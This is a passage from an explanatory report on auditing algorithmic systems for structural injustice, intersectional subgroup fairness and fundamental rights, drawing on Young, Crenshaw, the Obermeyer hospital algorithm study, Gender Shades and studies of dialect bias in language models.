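Structural injustice is the broader condition. Young used "structure" to mean institutional rules, routines and resources, as well as physical things such as buildings and roads. In the definition Kasirzadeh quotes, structural injustice exists when social processes systematically threaten large groups with domination or with losing the means to develop their capacities, while widening other people's opportunities. It results from many people and institutions pursuing their own goals, mostly within accepted rules.

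Young's own example, which Himmelreich and Lim retell in *AI and Structural Injustice*, has no obvious party to blame like the technology company in Mandy's city. Sandy, a single mother, has to leave her flat when a developer buys the building. She settles for a place 45 minutes from work and spends her savings on a car. The new landlord then asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. She and her children face homelessness, even though everyone she dealt with may have been decent and law-abiding.

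In Young's account, only social groups can be oppressed. Members of a social group share a history or status that shapes how they see themselves and how others see them. People who share only an attribute, such as the make of car they drive, are an aggregate. Machine learning routinely produces aggregates. If an insurer's model overcharged drivers of one make, Naudts would treat this as a matter of justice but would not call it oppression. But an aggregate can become a social group. Young describes assimilated Jews in Vichy France who came to see themselves as Jews only after others had marked them out.

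The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reached a similar position within the debate about equality. In the 1999 essay "What Is the Point of Equality?", Anderson argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community of equals rather than compensate people for bad luck. Philosophers call this view relational equality. The essay imagines a State Equality Board that sends money to the ugly and the untalented, with letters explaining their inferiority. The letters would be insulting even if the sums were right. An auditor who applied this view would examine how a welfare system treats claimants as well as what it pays them. Naudts cites Virginia Eubanks's work on automated welfare, in which poor, old and disabled people must give up their privacy to get help. A relational egalitarian could object to that even if every payment were correct.

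### Five forms, five audit questions

Young found no single criterion that fits every oppressed group, and she thought arguments over whose oppression is most fundamental had been fruitless. She therefore divided oppression into five forms, which Naudts applies to data-driven systems.

Exploitation means that people control another group's work or energy and use it for their own purposes and benefit. Marx tied it to class, but Young thought it could also be based on gender and race, according to Oxford University Press's summary of the essay. An auditor would ask who does the work that a system depends on, and who gains from it. AI developers outsource much of their data labelling to low-income countries, where some workers sort violent, sexual or hateful material with little or no psychological support. Their work reduces how much of this material other people see, but automated systems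 reward the workers by the number of tasks they finish, which gives them a reason to look at more of it.

Marginalization is exclusion from economic, social and cultural life. An auditor should find out whose needs never enter the system. Boston's Street Bump app used the motion sensors in residents' phones to detect potholes for the city to repair. Poorer residents were less likely to own a smartphone, and ownership among older residents could be as low as 16 percent. Testing how accurately the app detected bumps would not have revealed the streets from which nobody sent data. Collecting more data is not always the answer, because sex workers and political dissidents may have good reason to stay out of a database, and a city should still consider their interests.

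Powerlessness is a lack of authority over the rules one lives under, even through a representative. Delivery drivers often cannot see how an algorithm sets their pay, and they push themselves to their limits for fear that it will dismiss them. Naudts discusses these drivers under exploitation, but they fit here too, since the forms overlap. The auditor would ask who sets the rules and whether the drivers can contest them. Not every lack of power counts, however, since older people who avoid the internet have little influence over data but may have plenty in politics.

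Cultural imperialism occurs when a dominant group's experience becomes the norm and everyone else becomes invisible, a stereotype or an "Other". Naudts cites airport body scanners that wrongly flag transgender and gender-nonconforming travellers as security threats because the designers had a fixed idea of the male and female body. An auditor looking for cultural imperialism would ask whose body, language or way of life the designers took as standard.

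Violence counts as oppression when the surrounding society makes attacks on a group possible and even acceptable. A scanner can malfunction for anyone, but its design exposes trans travellers to invasive searches, on top of the threats they already face elsewhere. Naudts's other example is predictive policing, which police forces have kept using on communities that already suffer police brutality, despite known error rates. An auditor would check whether a system exposes a group to force and whether the people in charge tolerate that exposure.

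Audits need to check for domination separately, and the evidence is more likely to be in contracts and appeal procedures than in outputs. A platform that can change its algorithm at will dominates its users even when it makes no changes.

### Widening the object of the audit

To answer these questions, an auditor has to look beyond the single decision to the people who produced the data and the place where an organisation uses the system. Himmelreich and Lim give the example of cameras that read licence plates and compare them with a list of wanted cars. Suppose the cameras wrongly match one car in 10,000, whoever is driving. If residents of one district pass them 200,000 times a month and residents of another 50,000 times, the first district gets 20 false matches and the second gets five. An auditor would find this fourfold gap by checking where the police put the cameras, but not by testing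 their error rates, which are equal. If the busier roads run through Black neighbourhoods, Black residents bear most of the false matches.

An audit can next examine the institution around the system. Naudts argues that a hiring algorithm affects more than access to one job, because having a job opens up many other opportunities. Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, goes further and judges "Algorithmic Activity" as a whole, meaning how people research, develop, train and deploy algorithms. Balch concludes that this activity is unjust because economic power dominates it, and points to the large technology companies' control of hardware, research money and widely used software libraries. Even if that is true, an auditor could not use it to distinguish a commercial system that harms poor people from one that helps them, because it applies equally to both. An audit still needs a specific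 target, though that target can be a labelling contract or a hospital's referral rules.

### The health algorithm

The 2019 audit of the hospital algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness shows how much an auditor can learn by tracing a decision back to the institution. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had rare access to the commercial tool's inputs, target and predictions, and to the later health records of the patients it scored. Hospitals used the tool to choose patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

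The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the next year.

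The cost predictions had little racial bias. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the 3.8 among white patients, and their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were more severe. Costs were similar despite this difference in health because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

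To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated an algorithm without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. (Himmelreich and Lim misreport these figures as the share of Black patients who got help and the share who should have.)

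That simulation used illnesses recorded during the year in question, which would not be available in advance. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained new tools on past data and varied only the outcome being predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the tool predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The illness tool was only modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients, since its top 3 percent of patients accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent under the cost tool.

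Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could in principle have corrected the scores. The researchers compared actual enrolment with enrolment under four simulated rules for filling the same number of places.

| Who gets a place | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
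| Among patients with similar scores, those with the most predicted chronic conditions | 26.9% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors undid a small part of the bias. This may overstate the doctors' effect, because the paper's test shows that chance could explain the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

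### What each reading explains

A distributive reading explains much of this. Places in the programme are scarce and illness gives patients a claim to them, so equally ill patients should have equal chances, whatever their race. The researchers tested a form of calibration, which the algorithm passes if the outcome is cost and fails if the outcome is illness. On the distributive reading, illness is the outcome that matters, which also suggests the remedy that the manufacturer adopted.

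Obermeyer and colleagues discuss two kinds of reason why care for Black patients costs less than care for equally sick white patients. Poor patients may struggle to get to a clinic or to take time away from work and children, even when they have insurance, as everyone in this study did. Race can also affect care directly. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients also had lower costs for outpatient specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Georgetown CCF, a health policy centre, reports a similar pattern for conditions such as asthma and hypertension, where inpatient and emergency care pushed Black patients' spending above the average.

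None of this changes when the manufacturer picks a better target. The corrected algorithm gives more Black patients a nurse, but it doesn't make clinics easier for them to reach. It may also still miss some of the sickest people, because a count of chronic conditions includes only those that have been diagnosed, and the data never included people without insurance. The structural reading also suggests looking for the same fault in other algorithms. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so relying on cost was an industry-wide practice.

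### Attempts to measure it

Researchers have begun to build measures for injustices that fairness metrics overlook. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) focuses on epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. One kind is testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. Another is hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience.

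Quaresmini and colleagues express each kind as a deficit, Δ = |I* − I|, where I* is the ideal condition and I the actual one. If a user's posts deserve a credibility of 0.9 and a platform's ranking gives them 0.6, the deficit is 0.3. They then use measures from economics to show how credibility, attention or opportunity is spread across a population. The Gini index measures how concentrated the resource is. The dissimilarity index measures how differently two groups are distributed, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B see a feed with a large audience, and everyone else sees one with a small audience, the index is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6.

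The researchers tested the measures on a simulated platform with 100 users in two equal groups. Boosting randomly chosen users made attention more unequal overall than boosting one group did, but boosting one group separated the groups much more. An auditor who looked only at overall inequality would have preferred the policy that divided people by identity. Boosting one group also spread opinions further apart across the population but brought the two groups' opinions closer together.

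These are useful warnings about relying on one index. But the simulation measures attention and opinions without a standard for how much attention anyone deserves, so it does not calculate the deficits that the theory defines. Concentrated attention might be unjust, or it might mean that a few users know more than the rest. Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers do not capture the whole wrong and that a poor proxy could hide it. They leave the analysis of several groups at once, and of excess credibility for favoured speakers, to later work. Their approach also treats being heard as a good to distribute, which Young would have accepted only as a partial account of injustice.

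Ferrara uses "structural" in another sense, for the relationships in networks and rankings. For example, a route planner might improve traffic across a city but leave one neighbourhood's shops with too few passers-by. Ferrara also developed a test of whether a ranking still depends on gender after accounting for relevant features such as education. A ranking passes if education explains the whole gap, but this would not answer Young's question about why women had less of that education.

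### Whom to hold to account

Audits exist to hold someone to account, which is difficult when nobody is to blame. Young's answer was the social connection model, under which everyone who takes part in the processes behind an injustice shares a responsibility to change them. This responsibility is forward-looking and does not depend on guilt. Himmelreich and Lim compare it with accidentally spilling water on somebody's laptop, where you should pay for the repair even though you did nothing blameworthy.

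As Kasirzadeh explains, Young thought people's responsibility for structural injustice varies with their power over the process, privilege within it, interest in changing it, and ability to organise with others. In the health case, the manufacturer had the power to change the target. Hospitals and insurers benefited from the existing arrangement and could use some of that benefit to improve access to care. Black patients had the strongest interest in change, and under Young's model even they have some responsibility, though often only to organise and put pressure on the powerful. Patients' groups, churches and unions could help them do that.

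This answer identifies who should receive an audit's findings, but it gives no formula for dividing up the work and is easy to ignore. Young accepted that people who benefit from a structure usually need pressure before they act. An audit can provide some of that pressure. Before 2019 the manufacturer could say that it had followed industry practice. Once it had confirmed the bias on its own data, continuing unchanged would have been a choice. Kasirzadeh notes that we sometimes rightly blame people who fail to take forward-looking responsibility seriously. Auditors could therefore use a second audit to hold a company to account in the ordinary sense.

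### What would clear a system

Another worry, which Himmelreich and Lim report from sceptics, is that structural injustice is a set of conjectures with no causal mechanism. If an unequal result shows that structures are at work and an equal result shows that they are hidden, no system could pass an audit.

Structural explanations can be testable. Some people trace Black Americans' distrust of medicine to the Tuskegee study, an infamous experiment on Black men with syphilis. Himmelreich and Lim cite evidence that too few Black Americans know about Tuskegee for it to explain the distrust directly. Evidence can count against a structural hypothesis in the same way if the hypothesis is specific enough about what caused what.

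Data about outcomes will rarely be sufficient. In an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out that many different causal models can produce the same dataset. For example, records of visa decisions might look identical whether or not religion influenced the decisions. Kusner and Loftus recommend adding experiments and expert knowledge, and checking how much a conclusion depends on unobserved factors.

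To make a structural finding falsifiable, an auditor would therefore name the group and the disadvantage, and trace each step from the institution through the system to the result. The auditor would also identify a rival explanation, state in advance what evidence would favour it, and have enough data to detect that evidence. The central claim about the health algorithm meets this standard. It would have been wrong if equally ill Black and white patients had cost the same, or if changing what the algorithm predicted had not changed who was selected. The claims about why Black patients cost less are more tentative, because the study did not test them.

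An auditor could test Kasirzadeh's prediction about Mandy in a similar way, by spending several years following applicants who fell just above and just below the lending cutoff and comparing their debts and evictions. If borrowers were more often solvent and still in their homes than rejected applicants, that would refute the claim that the loans made people like Mandy worse off. The company could still be responsible for driving up the rents.

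## Intersectionality and the choice of groups to measure

ProPublica and the researchers who studied the hospital algorithm both compared Black people with white people. This comparison can hide a problem that affects only Black women, because it averages their results with those of Black men. Comparing women with men can hide it too. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) named this problem intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. The term refers to the claim that forms of oppression such as racism and sexism combine into disadvantages that no single form explains.

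### Two tests that missed Black women

Crenshaw's first example comes from a General Motors plant in St. Louis. In January 1974, during a recession, the company cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, laying off the most recently hired workers first. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had employed one Black woman before 1970, as a janitor. It hired 137 in 1973, but Black women were still under 2 percent of its workers at the end of that year. The layoffs affected people hired after May 1968, so every Black woman in production lost her job. Five Black women sued, arguing that the seniority system perpetuated the effects of past discrimination.

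The trial court would hear a claim about race or a claim about sex, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim partly because General Motors had employed women for years. They included the "cushion room" workers who made seats and upholstery, none of whom were Black. The court thought the race claim was viable but wanted to merge it with another lawsuit about race at the company. The plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. The court feared that recognising Black women as a class would open a "Pandora's box" of new protected groups. The appeal judges did not entirely accept this reasoning, but they upheld part of the ruling on other grounds after two new Supreme Court decisions.

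In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman tried to sue on behalf of all the women at her company. The courts refused to let her because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, and they doubted that she could represent white women. She then had to prove her case with statistics on Black women alone. There were so few that promoting two would have brought their share of supervisors up to the expected level, and the court would not find discrimination on that basis. Another court had told Black women that they could not sue as a separate group at all. Crenshaw notes that white men who sue for "reverse discrimination" are also combining race and sex, yet courts do not seem to find their claims strange.

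The courts had taken white women's experience as the model of sex discrimination and Black men's as the model of race discrimination. Crenshaw thought this whole framework needed rethinking, and that adding a category for Black women would not be enough.

In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins used the phrase "matrix of domination" for the way a society organises race, class, gender and other systems of power together. The same person can be privileged in one system and penalised in another. A white woman, for example, may be privileged by her race and penalised by her gender. Collins later distinguished four domains of power. The structural domain consists of large institutions such as law and the labour market, and the disciplinary domain covers the rules and surveillance that organisations use to manage people. The hegemonic domain covers the ideas that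 make these systems seem natural, and the interpersonal domain covers how people treat each other day to day.

At the St. Louis plant, state laws that limited women's working hours belong to the structural domain, and the "last hired, first fired" rule belongs to the disciplinary domain. Beliefs about which jobs suited women would be hegemonic, and a foreman's treatment of a new worker would be interpersonal. A table of layoffs by race and sex would show the combined effect of all four, but not how they produced it.

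### How averages cancel out

The statistical part of the problem is easy to reproduce. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of four groups and makes these errors:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15 | 5 | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| White | 5 | 15 | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Both | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

An auditor who checked error rates by race and then separately by gender would find 10 percent for every group, even though Black women and white men face three times the error rate of Black men and white women.

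In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a classifier that accepts all Black men and all white women and nobody else. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender. They call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen without anyone intending it, because training a model to equalise results by race and by gender does not also train it to equalise them for Black women. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common methods for removing bias often met their targets for single attributes but still left substantial gaps between subgroups.

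### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru first found that 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the people in two existing collections of test photographs had lighter skin. They then assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators labelled each face by gender and by the Fitzpatrick scale, dermatologists' six-point classification of skin, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the photographs through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

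| Error rate, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, but its other columns fit only if the figure is the share of each group's faces that the software got wrong.)

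Every product already did worse on women than on men and worse on darker faces than on lighter ones, so the gaps did not cancel out here. Measuring the subgroups showed where the errors were concentrated. With Face++, skin colour made almost no difference to the error rate among men, and the error rate for lighter-skinned women was about 5 points higher than for lighter-skinned men. If the two effects simply added up, the error rate for darker-skinned women would have been about 6 percent, but it was 34.5 percent.

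Worse photographs from African parliaments might have explained the result, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were good and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's product made no errors on the South African men or lighter women but misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker women. That makes poor image quality an unlikely explanation, although the set had only about 27 lighter women, and zero errors on 27 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10 percent. The researchers also cautioned that skin colour might not be the whole cause, because the training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender.

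The companies had advance notice of the results, and all three released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that errors on darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Error rates for darker women were much higher at two companies that the first audit had not named, at 31.4 percent for Amazon and 22.5 percent for Kairos. This suggests that naming companies leads them to improve, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The gap between the best and worst subgroups shrank to 1.5 points at Microsoft but was still nearly 17 at IBM. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker women on its own copy of the test, because it counted only answers that the software scored at 99 percent confidence or higher.

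Those figures describe products from 2017 and 2018, and a product that gets better at guessing gender does not necessarily get better at other tasks. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested how well 189 face recognition algorithms could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, and African American women often had the highest rate.

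Researchers have since turned to software that generates faces. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), for example, studies image models from Google and OpenAI. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) combined the two questions by giving generated faces to three gender classifiers. On faces of Black women generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, two of the classifiers, InsightFace and DeepFace, were right only 58.5 percent of the time. The third, FairFace, was right at least 95.5 percent of the time for women of every race tested. A generated face has no true gender beyond the prompt that produced it, so the errors could have occurred because the generator drew ambiguous faces. FairFace's accuracy makes this explanation less likely.

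### Too many groups and too few people

*Gender Shades* had only four subgroups, with at least 270 people in each. An auditor who records sex and disability with two values each, race with five, age with four and religion with three would have 2 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 240 subgroups. A sample of 10,000 people, which is large for an audit, would average about 42 people per subgroup.

In a subgroup of 42 people, an auditor could easily measure a true error rate of 10 percent as anything from about 1 to 19 percent. If the auditor tested all 240 subgroups at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 12 would look unfairly treated by chance alone. Subgroups also vary in size, so some would contain two or three people and others nobody. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 subgroups for a plausible European audit, without including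 age. The same 10,000 people would then average fewer than four per subgroup.

Kearns and colleagues respond by giving less weight to smaller groups. Let α be a group's share of the population and β the gap between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. A system passes if α × β is no more than a chosen limit γ for every group. Their example classifier accepts only Black men and white women. Black women are a quarter of the population and have an acceptance rate of zero, against 50 percent overall. For them, α × β is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the classifier fails by a wide margin if γ is, say, 0.01.

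An auditor can also examine groups broader than the 240 cells by leaving some attributes unspecified, for instance Black women of any age or religion. There are 1,079 such groups in the example above. Kearns and colleagues require the groups to come from a defined class, because otherwise anyone could collect the people a system had misclassified, call them a subgroup and report an error rate of 100 percent.

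With many attributes, even finding the worst-treated group is difficult. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to the machine learning problem of finding a rule that predicts something slightly better than chance when no rule predicts it perfectly. If a rule that uses only protected attributes can predict a tool's decisions, the people it picks out are being treated differently. Under standard assumptions about computation, no fast method is certain to find such a rule in every dataset, but ordinary learning algorithms often find one in practice, so auditors can use them to search. Kearns and colleagues also built a training method in which one program produces a classifier, a second searches for the group it treats worst, and the first then adjusts the classifier. They used it on the American communities data with 18 protected attributes.

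Himmelreich and colleagues point out a serious flaw in the weighting. If the limit γ is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the data can never fail the test, even if the system is wrong about every member. In the sample of 10,000, this would exempt all 240 cells. A company might also pass by collecting less data on a group. Suppose a group's accuracy is 70 points below average. If the group makes up 1 percent of the data, its score is 0.007, which passes. At 2 percent, its score is 0.014, which fails, although the system has not changed. Himmelreich and colleagues object that a fairness standard should not be lower for groups that have historically faced discrimination, and those groups are often small in the data.

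They suggest dropping the comparison with the average and asking whether the system works well enough for each group. An auditor can then put the burden of proof on either side. The "optimist" auditor presumes a system is fair and fails it only if the data show that some group's accuracy is below the minimum. The "pessimist" passes it only if the data show that every group's accuracy is above the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 85 percent and the system is right for 80 percent of the 42 people in a group. The margin of error under their formula is 1.64 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 42), or about 10 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent. The optimist passes the system and the pessimist fails it. With 1,000 people and the same accuracy, the margin shrinks to about 2 points, and both auditors fail the system.

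The pessimist's rule seems better suited to a system that can deny people benefits or liberty, because it gives the developer a reason to find out how the system treats small groups, whereas under the optimist's rule the developer benefits from not knowing. But if the list of groups were long enough, the pessimist would reject almost any system, including some that treat everybody well.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the size-adapted tests that Ferrara's thesis later included, and shows how small a group can be before such a test becomes useless. If a tool refuses 30 percent of applicants overall, six refusals in a group of ten are the fewest that count as evidence of a disparity. If it refuses 50 percent, the minimum is nine. If it refuses 90 percent, even the refusal of every member counts as evidence only when the group has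 at least 35 members, because a shorter run of refusals could too easily be luck (0.9^35 is about 0.025). This matters for hiring software, which may turn down nearly everyone. By the same arithmetic, a tool that rejects 95 percent of applicants could refuse every member of a group of 70 without giving an auditor significant evidence of a disparity.

Ferrara and colleagues use Bayesian estimates for groups that are above the limit but still small. These estimates start from a range of plausible rates and narrow it as data arrive. In a simulation with six subgroups, *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) also found Bayesian estimates more accurate than bootstrapping, a method that repeatedly resamples the same data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) also takes reliability into account during training, so that developers do not try to correct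 gaps that may be noise.

These methods protect companies from false accusations and let auditors admit when they don't know, but they cannot supply missing evidence. An applicant in a group of 20 may be in the same position as Moore at Hughes Helicopters, with a complaint that may be true and a sample too small to prove it. A finding of "no significant disparity" in such a group should not clear the system. The auditor can gather more evidence by recruiting more people from that group, sending the system matched test cases, or interviewing the people affected.

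### Groups that nobody names

Auditors usually sort people by a label in a database, but a system can respond to a group without being given the label. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models react to African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge the same person speaking in two dialects or languages. Each prompt contained either a tweet in African American English or a version of it in standard American English, and none mentioned race. The researchers then compared what each model inferred about the tweet's author.

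The team tested five families of models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid", and matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7 percent of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty over life in prison for 27.7 percent of the first group and 22.8 percent of the second.

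When the researchers asked GPT-4 about Black people directly, it gave mostly positive adjectives. Training with human feedback had reduced the prejudice that a direct question reveals but not the prejudice triggered by dialect. An auditor who varied only the word "Black" in a prompt could have concluded that the newer models were much fairer than they were.

No court decides cases this way, so the percentages do not measure harm to real defendants. They do show that dialect alone could change a decision, which is a reason to test any model that reads people's own writing, such as job applications or messages to a benefits office. The experiment also treats speakers of the dialect as one group, so it cannot show whether a model judges Black women who use it differently from Black men, which was Crenshaw's question.

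Tests of newer models have found dialect bias in other languages. Minh Duc Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, paired sentences in seven regional dialects with standard German. Every model they evaluated associated dialect speakers with negative traits and showed the same bias in its decisions. The bias was stronger when the model was told that someone spoke a dialect than when it was shown the dialect itself, the reverse of what Hofmann and colleagues found. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about German dialect speakers. An auditor therefore has to test how a model responds both to a group's name and to indirect signals of membership, such as dialect.

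### Subgroup parity without an account of power

Several philosophers and computer scientists think this research uses the word "intersectionality" without most of its meaning. Youjin Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that researchers have studied the intersection of attributes, such as race and gender, when the idea was about the intersection of oppressions, such as racism and sexism. Anaelia Ovalle and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, a review of 30 papers on AI fairness. Most of the papers reduced intersectionality to improving a metric across demographic subgroups. Any discussion of power was mostly about power within the AI system's development, with little about the society around it.

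Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 American police departments which found that Black people were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face recognition searches. Software that was equally accurate for all groups would benefit Black women by giving them fewer false matches, but, as with the licence-plate cameras, it would not change how often the police searched for them. It would also give them no say over the searches, so it would not address what Young called powerlessness.

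Kong also sees a dilemma in the choice of subgroups. An auditor can keep dividing, from Black women to disabled Black women to older disabled Black women, until each group contains one person. Or the auditor can stop at some point, which seems arbitrary and may hide unfairness within the remaining groups.

Kong's first objection is right about what parity can establish. The dilemma is less damaging, because auditors can give reasons to stop subdividing groups. Young's distinction between social groups and mere aggregates provides one. A history of exclusion from car plants is a reason to examine Black women as a group, while there may be no comparable reason to examine left-handed men born in March. Auditors can still choose wrongly, since they may not know every group that a society mistreats. A search like that of Kearns and colleagues can find groups nobody thought to list, but someone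 then has to check whether the pattern reflects a social division or an accident of the data.

The critics can also undervalue measurement. Crenshaw used statistics throughout when discussing the Hughes case, and objected to the court's narrow choice of which statistics counted. *Gender Shades* was a simple comparison of four subgroups, but it named powerful companies, and campaigners and legislators then used it to argue for limits on police use of face recognition. In June 2020, after protests against racism across the United States, IBM withdrew its face recognition product.

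### Contested categories

Measuring subgroups also requires assigning people to them. Racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and an audit that sorts everyone into five races and two genders can make those divisions look like natural facts. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided racial labels partly for this reason and partly because people who share a racial category can have very different skin tones. They acknowledge that their substitute, the Fitzpatrick scale, describes lighter skin in more detail than darker skin.

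They used binary gender labels because the products did, and acknowledged that these leave out transgender identities. Their annotators relied on names, titles and appearance. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) treats this as a deeper fault of gender recognition software, because gender is a matter of self-identification. It cites a 2019 study in which commercial services performed consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. "Male" and "female" are both wrong for a non-binary person, so improving accuracy would not help, and an audit that uses the product's categories will not detect the error.

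The usual reply is that a disparity goes unnoticed if nobody measures it. Buolamwini and Gebru mention an earlier NIST study of gender classifiers that used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity. None of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean, so it could reveal little about Black faces. Another study divided people into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian" and reported that ethnicity had no effect. Similarly, if a collection of skin images has no labels for skin colour, nobody can check whether a program trained to detect melanoma works on dark skin.

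An auditor can often choose between perceived and self-reported group labels based on the purpose of the audit. If the worry is that a system reacts to how people look or write, the relevant category is the one others perceive, whatever the person's own identity. An audit for misgendering needs the person's own account, because nothing else can show that the system was wrong. The two labels can differ for the same person, so an auditor should report which one was used and who assigned it. People may also have good reasons to withhold the information, and the law sometimes restricts its collection. An auditor can accommodate them by accepting self-descriptions outside the fixed list and reporting how many people declined to answer.

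## Fundamental rights and the proportionality test

An audit may never produce a statistically significant result for a job applicant whose subgroup has only 20 members. Fundamental rights law offers that applicant another route, because each person holds a right individually, regardless of how the group fares. A specific party, usually a state, owes that right, and a court can enforce it. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell et al., 2022) cites the philosopher Henry Shue, who defines a right as a justified demand that society guarantee people the actual enjoyment of something against standard threats. Good average results do not meet that demand, because a benefits office that has treated 99,000 claimants properly still owes the next claimant proper treatment.

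The two most important fundamental rights texts in Europe are the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Convention binds the states that have signed it, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets it. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law. Private companies mostly encounter these rights through statutes, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

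Some rights are absolute. No government may torture anyone for any reason, so if an automated asylum system sent people back to countries where they faced torture, ministers could not defend it by citing its speed or low error rate. But most rights that come up in AI audits, including privacy and freedom of expression, can be limited. An auditor who finds that a system interferes with privacy still has to ask whether the interference is justified.

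### The steps of the test

European courts answer that question with a proportionality test. Suppose a benefits office wants to read claimants' social media posts to find people who are hiding that they live with a partner.

1. Does the measure touch a protected right? Private life covers personal data and identity as well as secrets, so it does.
2. Does it interfere with that right? Collecting and analysing the posts is an interference, even if the office never acts on them.
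3. Does the law provide for it? The rule must be accessible, and clear enough for people to foresee how it could affect them.
4. Does it serve a legitimate aim? The Convention's article on private life lists the permitted aims, which include public safety and the country's economic well-being.
5. Is it suitable? Reading the posts has to help find fraud.
6. Is it necessary? If checking the address register would work about as well, the office should do that.
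7. Is the balance fair? Even a necessary measure can fail, for instance if the office reads thousands of people's posts to recover a small sum.

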